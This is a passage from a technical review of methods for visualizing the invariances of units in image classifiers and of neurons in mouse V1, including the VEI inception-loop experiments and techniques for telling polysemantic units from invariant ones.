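The choice of threshold matters less if researchers examine several levels. In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) studied level sets, which are sets of images that give a unit the same activation. They used a version of ResNet-50 whose training included images altered to fool it, and an image generator that kept the images fairly natural. They searched at 11 activation levels for 60 units in each of six layers, which took 792,000 optimization runs.

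Each search optimized an image to produce a particular activation while being either as different as possible from the unit's best image or as similar as possible to it. Some searches started at the best image and others at random points. In two middle layers, searches from random points found images about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from the best image as searches that started there. The ratio was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce infer that ridges connect the peaks of a middle-layer unit, while the peaks of a higher-layer unit are more isolated.

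If so, the diverse images of a middle-layer unit may belong to one continuous family, while those of a higher unit are more likely to be separate facets. This inference assumes a local search can reach every image connected to its starting point. If the search stalls partway along a winding ridge, the ratio would also exceed 1, even though the images are connected.

They also searched from the peak for the images most and least similar to it at the same activation level. In the second-to-last layer, the least similar image was only about 1.8 times as far from the peak as the most similar one, so the response falls at much the same rate in every direction. For middle-layer units, the response dropped steeply in some directions and was almost flat in others. The flat directions are the invariances that Cadena and colleagues' method is designed to find.

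The choice of distance affects which of these directions appear. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. The method starts from a reference image that activates a unit strongly, then searches for images that are as far as possible from the reference in a chosen layer but activate the unit about as much. A gradient-free evolutionary algorithm proposes the images. It searches for images that no other image beats on both goals at once, instead of fixing a weight λ.

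The researchers applied it to 77 class outputs of ResNet-50, including the one for "cup", with three choices of layer:

- With distance measured between pixels, the images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast.
- With distance measured in a middle layer, they differed mainly in texture and colour.
- With distance measured in a late layer, they tended to differ in viewpoint or in the number of objects.

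These labels are the researchers' own descriptions, but the differences are measurable. A simple classifier could identify which layer had produced an image with near-perfect accuracy for a standard ResNet-50, and with more than 80% accuracy for a version trained to resist misleading changes to its input, compared with 33% by chance. A set of diverse images therefore depends on the layer used, and it may omit changes that would also leave the unit's response high.

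Tausani and colleagues accept larger losses of activation. When they measured distance between pixels in the more resistant network, average activation fell 34% from its level on the reference image, compared with the 10% that Cadena and colleagues allowed. Their objective also pushes each image away from the reference but not from the other images, so variety within the set depends on random starts, and two runs could end at the same distant image.

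Like the Gram matrix term, a distance measured in any layer can reward features that do not affect the unit's response, such as background colour. The same covering test applies here. Covering such a background leaves the response unchanged, while covering the stripes in a complex cell's patch eliminates the response.

A more recent method concerns whole classifiers. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, study changes that leave every class output the same. A classifier's last layer multiplies a list of features f by a weight matrix W. If Wν = 0, then

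W(f + ν) = Wf + Wν = Wf,

so adding ν has no effect on any output. All such vectors ν form the null space of W. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 class outputs, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

The method removes the part of an image's features that lies in the null space, then translates the features from before and after the removal into the representation used by CLIP. The angle between the two translations measures how much the content has changed. In one test, the researchers moved features of sports cars toward "jellyfish" within the null space, which cannot change the class outputs. They used steps that changed the overall content by 40 degrees in every network. The features moved 12 degrees closer to the description of a jellyfish in ResNet-50 and 5 degrees closer in DinoViT, a vision transformer.

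The null space contains only the directions that all 1,000 outputs of ResNet-50 ignore, so this method doesn't visualize a single unit and can't show what distinguishes one unit's invariances from another's. Keeping just one class output fixed would rule out only one direction of change and leave 2,047, most of which alter the outputs for other classes. The pictures are also less direct evidence than those of Cadena and colleagues, because a separate generator produces them from the translated features and Yadid and colleagues use them only as illustrations. The guarantee of equal outputs applies to the feature vectors, so a researcher would have to run each picture through the classifier to check whether it also holds for the picture.

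## Testing varied images on living neurons

A researcher can check an image optimized for a unit in an artificial network by running it through the network again. Researchers cannot compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, so they fit a network to the neuron's recorded responses, optimize images on that network, and show the images to the animal. The images can fail this test because the fitted network may predict the neuron's responses incorrectly.

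In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of images synthesized for diversity. They adapted Cadena and colleagues' 2018 method, which maximizes the smallest distance in a batch, and applied it to neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice.

### The inception loop

The experiment uses an inception loop, a procedure Walker, Sinz and Cobos introduced in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They synthesized one image per neuron, the most exciting input (MEI), which a model predicts will drive the neuron hardest. Ding and colleagues added 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs) per neuron, which differ from one another but should all drive it strongly. An earlier preprint called them diverse exciting inputs.

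The loop takes two days:

1. On the first day, show an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale natural images for half a second each. Record thousands of neurons with two-photon calcium imaging, which measures a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active.
2. Overnight, train four convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to an image, and average their predictions. The networks also receive the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.
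3. Use the networks to synthesize an MEI and 20 VEIs for each selected neuron.
4. On the second day, find the same neurons again and show the mouse the synthesized images.

The researchers kept 100 of the natural images out of the training data and showed each mouse these images ten times each. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to these images was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

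Ding and colleagues had to find the same neurons again on the second day, and they lost some in the process. They accepted a match only if the two positions were less than 10 micrometres apart, the neuron responded similarly to the 100 repeated images on both days, and the match passed a visual inspection. On average, 56% of the tested neurons in a session met all three conditions.

### The synthesis objective and the diversity index

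For a set of n = 20 images I₁ to I₂₀, the method minimizes

L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r₀, 0) − λ minᵢ≠ⱼ d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ).

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r₀ is the predicted response to the MEI, and d is the Euclidean distance between two images, computed over the pixels inside the neuron's receptive field. An image at 80% of the MEI response adds 0.05 to the sum in the first term, while an image at 90% adds nothing.

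Each image has to reach 85% by itself, whereas Cadena and colleagues applied their threshold only to the average of a set. But the loss doesn't reward responses above 85%, so the distance term will tend to push the images down to that level.

The optimization starts from 20 copies of the MEI, each with different random noise added, and runs for 3,000 steps. After each step, it resets the images to a fixed mean and contrast. Ding and colleagues repeated this with many values of λ and kept the set from the largest λ at which every image stayed above 85%.

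To compare neurons, they defined a diversity index:

D = (d − dₛ)/(d꜀ − dₛ).

In this formula, d is the average distance between a neuron's VEIs. dₛ is the same average for an ideal simple cell, which responds to a bar at one position, and d꜀ is the average for an ideal complex cell, which still responds when the bar shifts. If dₛ were 2 and d꜀ were 10, a neuron whose VEIs were 6 apart on average would have an index of 0.5.

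A threshold below 100% allows variety even in a linear filter, as the previous section calculated, so diverse images alone are not evidence of an invariance. To measure this effect, Ding and colleagues simulated 60 simple and 60 complex cells with noisy responses, fitted networks to those responses, and synthesized VEIs in the usual way. The simple cells' VEIs were striped patches with the same orientation, stripe width and phase, while the complex cells' VEIs varied in phase. The recorded neurons were spread continuously between the two simulated groups. Most of the variety in neurons near the complex-cell end must therefore come from something other than the threshold.

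### Responses in the mice

In eight mice, Ding and colleagues showed each of 500 neurons its MEI 20 times and each of its 20 VEIs once. Averaged over the set, the VEIs produced 75% of the response to the MEI. The networks had predicted 85%, and the shortfall was statistically significant.

An average over 20 images could include several that hardly drive the neuron. The researchers therefore chose ten VEIs for each of 149 neurons in two more mice and showed each image 20 times. Of these 1,490 images, 18.4% produced significantly less than 85% of the MEI response, or 3.0% after correcting for the number of tests.

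The remaining images may also have fallen short of 85%, because neurons respond so variably that a test with 20 repeats often misses a real shortfall. According to the researchers' power analysis, a rate of 18.4% would be expected if individual VEIs typically produced 64% to 73% of the MEI response. The typical VEI is therefore a strong stimulus, but weaker than the networks predicted.

The images were also specific to their neurons, rather than patterns that excite V1 in general. In one mouse, the researchers compared the responses of 61 neurons to their own images and to those made for the others. The neurons responded more strongly to their own MEIs and VEIs.

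Poor eyesight could also explain the similar responses. Mice see little fine detail, so two VEIs that look different to a person might look nearly identical to a mouse. To test this, Ding and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two VEIs was on the screen from the activity of the whole V1 population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% by chance, so the population does respond differently to the two images. A behavioural experiment would be needed to show whether the mouse can notice the difference.

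### Controls closer to the best image

A neuron might respond to its VEIs only because they resemble its MEI. If so, other images that resemble the MEI as closely should work equally well. Ding and colleagues made two sets of 20 control images for each neuron, all closer to the MEI in pixel distance than any of its VEIs:

- **Random directions:** they altered the MEI without regard to the predicted response, while keeping the altered images different from one another.
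- **Natural patches:** they searched more than 40 million patches of photographs for ones at a suitable distance from the MEI.

In 318 neurons from five mice, the random alterations produced 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the natural patches produced 63%.

A short calculation shows what this excludes. Suppose a neuron is a linear filter u, and u and every image x have length 1. Then

‖x − u‖² = 2 − 2u·x,

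so the distance from u, which is also the filter's MEI, completely determines the response. An image with a response of 0.85 is 0.55 away from u, and any closer image has a higher response. Passing the result through a threshold, or any other function that rises with u·x, never reverses this order. A simple cell of this kind would respond to the controls at least as strongly as to the VEIs.

The recorded neurons did the opposite. Ding and colleagues presented all the images at nearly the same mean and contrast, so the calculation should apply approximately. A single filter therefore can't explain the results, and the VEIs must differ from the MEI in specific ways that these neurons tolerate.

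The researchers chose the VEIs for their high predicted responses and the controls only for their distance, so the comparison tests whether the networks can identify some of the changes a neuron tolerates. It doesn't rule out other tolerated changes that the networks missed.

### Bipartite invariance

For some neurons, the VEIs were nearly identical to one another, as they would be for a simple cell. For a small group, they varied in phase, like those of a complex cell, and for others they looked like patches cut from different places in one texture. Many neurons showed a combination that Ding and colleagues named bipartite invariance, in which one part of the receptive field responds only to a fixed pattern in a fixed place, while the other part responds to a texture however it is shifted.

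The researchers turned this description into a model that generates images:

VEI = m_V T + m_F MEI.

T is a large texture, and m_V and m_F are masks that select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field. They built the images for each neuron as follows:

1. Find the pixels that vary most across the neuron's 20 VEIs, and assign them to the variable part. Assign the rest of the receptive field to the fixed part.
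2. Optimize a texture so that random crops from it, seen through the variable mask, produce a high predicted response.
3. Combine different crops with the fixed part of the MEI.
4. Repeat with variable parts of different sizes, and keep the size that gives the best balance of response and diversity.

If the variable part fills the whole receptive field, the model reduces to a pure texture detector, much like the one Cadena and colleagues used to measure shift invariance. In the mice, images from the bipartite model produced 86% of the response to the VEIs, compared with 31% for images from the full-texture model.

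The bipartite images have an advantage because they contain a piece of the MEI. If the variable part were tiny, they would be almost identical to the MEI and would drive the neuron whether or not the neuron was bipartite. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the neurons whose images consisted mostly of the fixed part, and the remaining neurons still responded strongly.

They also removed or replaced each part separately:

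| Part of the receptive field | Part masked out of the MEI | Part replaced in the bipartite images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 74% of the MEI response | 55% of the bipartite images' response, with random natural patches |
| Variable | 33% of the MEI response | 74% of the bipartite images' response, with other neurons' textures |

Both parts contribute to the response, and the content of each matters. The neurons lost much more of their response when the variable part was missing than when it held the wrong texture, although the two columns have different baselines. In the fixed part, a wrong pattern seems to have been worse than none, possibly because some patterns there suppress the neuron. The masking left some of the removed part visible at its edges, so the results probably understate how much each part matters.

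Two measurement problems might explain these results instead. Calcium imaging can mix the signals of neighbouring cells, so a simple cell next to a complex cell might look like one bipartite neuron. Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis on recordings from electrodes and found similar diversity and bipartite structure, neither of which was related to signs that a recording had mixed several cells. Uncorrected eye movements might also make a neuron seem tolerant to shifts, but networks trained only on trials with small eye movements, or only on trials with large ones, gave much the same results.

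The researchers also tried models in which both parts were shiftable textures, or in which a fixed pattern and a texture overlapped across the whole receptive field. Images from both kinds of model were less like the original VEIs and less effective.

Neurons may be bipartite to different degrees rather than forming a separate class. Ding and colleagues scored each neuron by how well its predicted response held up as they enlarged the variable part. The median score was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for V1 neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells.

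The researchers suggest that neurons whose receptive fields have a fixed part and a variable part help to find the boundaries of objects. In about 77% of these neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers compare them to units in artificial networks that detect fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They also ran more than a million crops of bird photographs through the fitted networks, and the crops with the highest predicted responses tended to have the edge of the bird near the division between the two parts. This evidence about object boundaries comes from the networks' predictions, not from new recordings.

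In a separate dataset that maps the connections between neurons, neurons receiving a connection had more diverse VEIs than the neurons sending it. The increase in the diversity index was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs. The analysis covered only 19 sending neurons.

### Changing the synthesis method

If the VEIs reflect the neurons, they shouldn't depend much on the details of how they were generated. For 97 neurons, Ding and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time. They started from noise instead of the MEI, retrained the networks from new random weights, used one network instead of four, and switched to a different architecture. They also replaced pixel distance with a measure of how differently the V1 population should respond to two images, and tried an entirely different synthesis method.

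In every case, the new VEIs resembled the neuron's original VEIs more than they resembled those of randomly chosen neurons, and they were about as diverse as the originals. Tausani and colleagues, by contrast, got clearly different images when they changed the layer in which they measured distance. They studied class outputs at the end of a deep network, whereas V1 is an early stage of vision, so the choice of distance measure may affect the images less there.

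Resembling the original more than another neuron's images is a fairly low standard. All the variants also learned from recordings of the same neurons, so a bias in the recordings would affect them all.

The different synthesis method comes from *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (2022). Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues started from the problem that a set of separate images doesn't show how to get from one to another. Averaging two images doesn't reliably give an intermediate one, because striped patches with opposite phases cancel out.

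Baroni and colleagues train a small network to represent a whole family of images, instead of optimizing pixels. The network takes a pixel's position (x, y) and an extra number z, and outputs that pixel's brightness. Running it for every position with z fixed produces one image, and the image changes gradually as z changes. Such a network is called an implicit neural representation because its weights replace a stored grid of pixels.

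The training works as follows:

1. Choose evenly spaced values of z between 0 and 2π, and shift them all by a small random amount.
2. Draw the image for each value, and set it to a fixed mean and contrast.
3. Run the images through the fitted model of the neuron.
4. Adjust the small network's weights to increase the average of

r(z)/r₀ + c log(N/F).

The first part is the response to the image relative to the response to the MEI. In the second part, N is the average of exp(s/τ) over images with nearby values of z, where s is the cosine similarity to the current image. F is the same average over images with distant values of z, and c sets the weight of this part. If all the images are identical, N equals F and log(N/F) is zero. If nearby images have a similarity of 0.9, distant images have a similarity of −0.2, and τ is 1, log(N/F) is 1.1. The objective therefore rewards images that change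 smoothly with z but are dissimilar at distant values of z.

The researcher also chooses whether the family of images forms a line or a loop. Feeding the network z alone gives a line, while feeding it cos z and sin z joins the two ends into a loop. On a simulated complex cell, the loop recovered every phase, but the line covered only half of them because the objective pushes its two ends to be as different as possible, and opposite phases differ most.

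With two extra numbers instead of one, the method could separate the two invariances of a simulated cell that tolerated changes in both phase and orientation. Each number controlled one invariance. At τ = 0.3 the network learned both, but at τ = 10 it learned only phase and did not use the other number. A missing invariance may therefore result from the choice of τ rather than from the neuron.

Baroni and colleagues also recovered phase invariance from a network fitted to complex cells in macaque V1. The method assumes that the images form a continuous family. It could approximate a simulated family with gaps, but a smooth path poorly describes a unit with separate facets.

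In a follow-up, *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) used these families to compare neurons. They learned the family for one neuron, then shifted, rotated, stretched and resized all its images together to drive a second neuron as strongly as possible. The result can depend on which neuron's family is used. A simple cell's single patch can fully drive a complex cell, but the complex cell's whole family can't fully drive a simple cell.

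Bashiri and colleagues found five clusters among the 100 best-predicted neurons from two macaques. The two largest were simple and complex cells, and a smaller one preferred checkerboard-like textures. Images learned from one fitted network activated the same neurons in a second network, which had a different architecture, at 89% of the level reached by images learned from the second network. The researchers chose the number of clusters partly by eye, and they say only a closed-loop experiment could confirm the clusters.

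### Neuron selection, fitted networks and rare images

Ding and colleagues chose most of the neurons they tested for having unusually diverse VEIs. In nine of the 14 mice in the main experiments, they calculated how diverse each neuron's VEIs should be given the size of its receptive field, then drew at random from the top half of the neurons that exceeded this expectation. If about half of all neurons exceed it, the tested neurons came from roughly the most diverse quarter by this measure. In the other five mice, they drew at random from all neurons that responded reliably and that the networks predicted well, and they report that the findings also held there.

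Choosing diverse neurons probably made the main test harder, since a neuron whose VEIs are nearly identical to its MEI would pass easily. It also makes the selected neurons a poor guide to how common bipartite invariance is. Requiring good predictions probably made the test easier, because the networks' predictions are more likely to hold for neurons they already predict well.

How well the fitted network matches the neuron also limits what such methods can find, as Tausani and colleagues point out. Showing the images to the mouse reveals when the network has predicted a strong response that doesn't occur. But if the network wrongly predicts a weak response to an image, the researchers never synthesize or show that image, so the error goes undetected. The experiment is therefore better at confirming an invariance than at showing that a neuron has no others.

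Networks that predict neural responses to natural scenes with similar accuracy can have different internal features. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained networks with eight different image encoders on the same recordings from mouse V1. Two of the networks predicted new responses almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. A simple classifier that used their internal features to identify the orientation of stripes was right 77.6% of the time with one network and 61.4% with the other. This result doesn't undermine VEIs, because they depend on a network's predictions and not directly on its internal features. But networks with similar predictions for natural scenes could still make different predictions for synthetic images, which is a good reason to test the images on the neurons themselves.

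Natural images very rarely produce responses as strong as VEIs are designed to produce. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops of photographs through the networks, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the MEI response. That is about 2,500 crops per neuron on average, but only 37% of neurons had more than 20, so a minority of neurons must account for nearly all of these crops. The crops that reached the threshold closely resembled the VEIs, though they were less diverse. This suggests that the VEIs show real features of natural images, at least for the neurons with enough crops to compare.

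For the other neurons, even a huge dataset would contain few images that produce responses near the top of the range, so synthesis is the practical way to study those responses. The synthesized images provide little information about how these neurons respond to ordinary scenes, which mostly produce much weaker activity. The 85% level also somewhat exaggerates how rare strongly activating natural images are, since the VEIs typically fell short of that level in the mice. At 64% of the MEI response, the lower end of the estimate for individual VEIs, the share of natural crops that reach the threshold rises to 0.17%, or about 70,000 per neuron.

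Researchers could avoid the fitted network by running the image search on the neuron itself. Tausani and colleagues' evolutionary algorithm needs only the measured response to each image, not a gradient. Their method also needs recordings from the earlier stage of vision where it measures distance between images, but they found that a small fraction of that stage's units is enough. So far they have tested it only on artificial networks. In an animal, every candidate image would take recording time, whereas a fitted network can evaluate millions of images overnight.

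## Telling polysemantic units from invariant ones

Ding and colleagues read the varied images for many mouse neurons as one pattern with a part that can shift. A varied set of images doesn't always have that explanation. Three accounts are compatible with almost any such set:

- The unit responds to one concept and tolerates variation in it, as the ball unit in GoogLeNet does with different types of ball.
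- The unit responds to one abstract feature, which the images share even though they look unrelated to a person.
- The unit responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is polysemantic.

Examining the images more closely often doesn't settle whether a unit is polysemantic or invariant. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes unit 1506 in a late layer of ResNet-50 as responding to white spots, either on dark circular objects or on birds' wings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same unit as an example of polysemanticity and lists clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks as what activates it.

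Inputs other than images sometimes help to tell the two apart. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined features computed from CLIP's image and text networks. The images that most activated feature 242 showed an assortment of objects, but the captions that activated it seemed to share strong emotion, such as the word "terrifying" and exclamation marks. The evidence is weak, since one of the four captions they print is about cat trees and expresses no obvious emotion. Most units in image networks can't be tested with captions, so researchers have to study how the unit computes its response.

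### The response between two facets

One test is to measure a unit's response along a path from one facet to another. For the patterns u and v of the model units, the path is x = cos φ u + sin φ v, with φ running from 0 to 90 degrees. The normalized midpoint, (u + v)/√2, is at φ = 45 degrees. The table gives each unit's response as a share of its own peak.

| Model unit | At u | At the midpoint | At v |
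|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: max(u·x, 0.9 v·x) | 100% | 71% | 90% |
| Sum: u·x + v·x | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Energy model: (u·x)² + (v·x)² | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The maximum has two peaks and falls to a low of 67% between them, just past the midpoint, whereas the energy model has a level ridge. A connected ridge suggests invariance because the image can change from u to v without lowering the response, so one description, such as "a striped patch with this orientation", may cover the whole path.

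The sum also responds strongly at the midpoint, but its response there is higher than at either end, which suggests that the unit adds up evidence from two patterns that may be unrelated. Even a level ridge doesn't prove that the unit is invariant, because the energy formula gives the same result for any orthogonal u and v, including a lipstick and a boar. Ordinary photographs contain striped patches with intermediate phases but not half-lipstick, half-boar images, so a researcher should also check whether real images fill the middle of the ridge and activate the unit there.

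A low response at the midpoint can also mislead, as it can in Cadena and colleagues' linear-combination index, because striped patches with opposite phases cancel out. A fairer test would look for a curved path between the two facets. It could start with a chain of images and adjust them to raise the lowest response in the chain while keeping neighbouring images similar. Finding a path with high responses throughout would prove that the facets are connected, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that they are separate, as in Wang and Ponce's searches.

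The facets have to be blended in the image, not in the layer just before the unit. Blending them in that layer would show a ridge of high activation between any two facets, even unrelated ones. Wei and colleagues' point about oranges implies this for class outputs. It also holds for a ReLU unit, because the inputs that activate it lie on one side of a flat boundary, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

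A curve with separate peaks shows which intermediate images activate the unit, but not how closely the meanings at its two ends are related. The "grocery store" output probably responds weakly to most blends of a vegetable display and a storefront, even though both are facets of one concept. GoogLeNet's unit 55 could produce the same curve between cats and cars, which are unrelated.

### Different causes for different facets

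Facets may also differ in which earlier units drive them, which would suggest that the network computes two things that happen to share an output. Bağcı and colleagues group a unit's activations in this way, and Dreyer and colleagues did so two years earlier with PURE:

1. Find the 100 images in ImageNet's test set that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, estimate how much every unit i in the previous layer contributed to the response of unit k, with the formula Rᵢ = Aᵢ ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ. Here A is a unit's activation.
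3. Write the contributions for each image as a vector, and divide the 100 vectors into two clusters with k-means.
4. Treat each cluster's centre as a "virtual" neuron, and assign any new image to the nearer centre.

The contributions leave out much of what is irrelevant to the unit. For example, unit 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its photographs also contain various airplanes and boats. These objects contribute little to the unit, but they change the layer's activations, so an earlier method that clustered the activations could separate photographs that the unit responds to in the same way.

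Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. They cropped each photograph to the region responsible for the unit's response, encoded the crops with CLIP, and compared distances within and between clusters. PURE's clusters were better separated than those from the activation-based method, and nearly as well separated as clusters based on DINOv2 features. DINOv2, a vision transformer, had the advantage of seeing the cropped images.

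Some of the resulting pairs look unrelated. In ResNet-50, unit 1929 responds to lipsticks and boars, unit 1381 to printed letters and orcas, and unit 915 to badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To estimate how common such units are, the researchers divided each unit's crops into two clusters by their CLIP codes. Splitting the crops made the groups somewhat more uniform for most of the 2,048 units, and the improvement was larger for "a few hundred". Of five units chosen at random, they judged two to have one meaning and three to be polysemantic. One of the three seemed to have three meanings, so two clusters were too few for it.

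The photographs for unit 271 include toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP places in separate groups. Their contribution vectors were close together, though, and Dreyer and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to triangular shapes in both. This is their study's best example of an abstract feature that would look like two concepts if judged by image similarity alone.

On the model units, the method succeeds where the midpoint test is ambiguous. If the previous layer computes u·x and v·x, and photographs contain one pattern or the other, the sum unit's contribution vectors form two clear clusters, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). However, a complex cell can produce the same two vectors. If the previous layer computes (u·x)² and (v·x)², a patch with phase φ contributes (cos² φ, sin² φ), which is (1, 0) at one phase and (0, 1) a quarter of a cycle later. Completely different earlier units drive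 the cell at those two phases, but it detects the same pattern at both. Being driven by different earlier units is therefore not enough to show that a unit is polysemantic.

Photographs with intermediate phases would fill the range between the two vectors, so the useful evidence is a gap between clusters, and k-means doesn't test for one. The method can also miss a real division. If a unit in the previous layer already responds to both dogs and violins, images of the two may have almost the same contribution vector one layer later. Tracing the contributions further back would help, which Dreyer and colleagues list as future work.

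### Splitting a unit without changing the network

PURE sorts a unit's images but does not split the unit itself. Bağcı and colleagues developed DUNE to split the unit into working parts. They also replaced k-means with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups, leaves out ambiguous points, and infers the number of groups from the data. A continuous range of phases would be more likely to stay in one group than with k-means.

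DUNE then divides the unit's incoming weights among the groups. For each earlier unit, it checks whether one or a few groups clearly depend on that unit more than the others do. If so, it gives those groups the whole weight; otherwise, it splits the weight equally among all the groups. A single setting determines how large the difference must be, and DUNE chooses the value that makes each part of the divided unit respond most to its own group and least to the others.

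For example, a unit might have weights (2, 1, 3) on three earlier units and respond to two groups of images, dogs and violins. The first earlier unit contributes mainly to the response to dogs, the second mainly to violins, and the third equally to both. DUNE splits the unit into a dog part with weights (2, 0, 1.5) and a violin part with weights (0, 1, 1.5). These weights add up to (2, 1, 3), so for any image the two parts add up to the original unit's response before its activation function. DUNE divides the bias in a similar way, so the network's output stays the same.

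This exactness preserves the network's predictions, but a random division of the weights would add up just as exactly, so the evidence that the division is correct comes from measuring the parts. In the last layer of DINOv2, a score for the similarity of the images that most activate a unit rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the parts. A second score, which measures how well a single concept assigned to each unit predicts its response to the whole image collection, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. When three vision-language models judged the similarity of the images instead, DUNE ranked second among the twelve representations, behind a form of matrix factorization.

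Splitting an invariant unit could also raise these scores. If DUNE divided the ball unit into a soccer-ball part and a golf-ball part, the images for each part would be more alike, even though the original unit had only one concept. Because the scores measure how uniform the parts are, a higher score is weak evidence that the original unit was polysemantic.

An intervention is more informative. Bağcı and colleagues had a model write captions for photographs, found the parts that most supported answering "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?", and suppressed them. At several rates of removing the target object, suppressing these parts kept more of the other objects in the captions than suppressing whole units did. Some whole units must therefore have carried information about both the target and other objects, which the parts separated.

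DUNE also has limits. It treats each unit separately, so parts of different units may represent the same concept. The parts are active on most images, and they can cancel one another because their values can be negative. So far the method works only on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions.

### Testing whether the clusters are real

Almost any set of images can be divided into groups, so a researcher needs to know how good a division would look by chance. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) proposed an index that compares a unit's clusters with randomized data. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a channel of ResNet-50, encode them with CLIP, and compute three scores:

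- Separation, S, measures how far apart the clusters are. If a patch is on average 1 away from its own cluster and 3 away from the nearest other cluster, it scores (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. The method tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the highest average.
- Label agreement, Q, measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the photographs, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
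- Nameability, D, compares each cluster's average code with 1,602 text prompts. It is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

Gupta and Kumar recompute each of the three scores on 20 randomized versions of the data. They express the real score as a number of standard deviations z above the randomized average, convert it with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiply the three results. A unit at chance level on every score gets 0.5³ = 0.125, while one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.68. In the last block of ResNet-50, a random real channel had a 98.7% chance of scoring above a random one from the null data.

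That figure is hard to interpret, because the randomization described for separation can't work. It rotates all 50 codes together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters are then exactly as well separated as in the real data, so the calibrated score should be about 0.5 for every channel. But Gupta and Kumar report that this score alone perfectly distinguishes real channels from null ones, so their program must have done something different. A suitable comparison would draw points from a single cloud with the same average and spread as the real codes, then cluster them in the same way.

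The index also doesn't reliably separate polysemantic units from merely multifaceted ones. Soccer balls and golf balls can form distinct clusters with different labels and obvious names, so the ball unit could score highly on all three measures. The nameability score doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both match "dog" would score well as long as no other prompt came close.

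Gupta and Kumar found higher values in the last block than in the one before it, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' impression that later units are more multifaceted. Part of the difference could come from the naming, since CLIP may be better at naming the objects and parts that drive late units than the textures that drive earlier ones. The rankings of units were also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches per unit correlated at only about 0.42 with those based on 50, and nameability scores from a different text encoder correlated at 0.21 with the originals.

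Their most useful idea is the patch swap. For ten high-scoring channels, they cut out the region of a photograph that most activated the channel and pasted in another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the response by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range. Pasting such a patch elsewhere in the image hardly changed the response at the original position. Filling the original region with a patch from an unrelated channel lowered the response, which shows that the clusters contain something specific to the channel.

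A patch from the channel's other cluster also lowered the response. Gupta and Kumar treat this as support for the clusters, but the drop is unexpected if the channel responds strongly to both. The second cluster may activate the channel less, or its patches may not activate it against the first cluster's background. Pasting patches from each cluster onto a plain background and comparing the responses would show whether each kind is enough to activate the channel by itself.

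### Neurons or learned directions

Mixed units led many researchers to conclude that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis. The simplest version of the argument needs only a change of coordinates. Let c be the strength of the evidence for a cat and d the strength of the evidence for a car, and suppose that two units compute

y₁ = (c + d)/√2 and y₂ = (c − d)/√2.

Unit y₁ responds to both cats and cars, but the combination (y₁ + y₂)/√2 equals c and responds only to cats. Such a combination is a direction in the layer's activation space. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also represent more features than they have units, using directions that overlap slightly. Applying an activation function to each unit separately somewhat encourages features to align with units, though *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* points out that this doesn't eliminate polysemantic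 units.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions. It converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of features a = max(Wx + b, 0), then tries to reconstruct x from them. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term keeps most features at zero for any one image, which should discourage a feature from mixing things that rarely occur together.

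Bağcı and colleagues' tests on DINOv2 let us compare several such autoencoders with the original units. In this table, similarity refers to the images that most activate a feature, and prediction refers to how well a single concept predicts that feature's responses.

| Representation | Similarity | Prediction | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
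| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Top-K autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The better autoencoders support the case for learned directions, since their features are much more uniform than the original units. The two weakest produced features whose images were less alike than those of the original units. These results depend on the autoencoders' settings. The JumpReLU version reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, so it may have kept too many features active to separate them.

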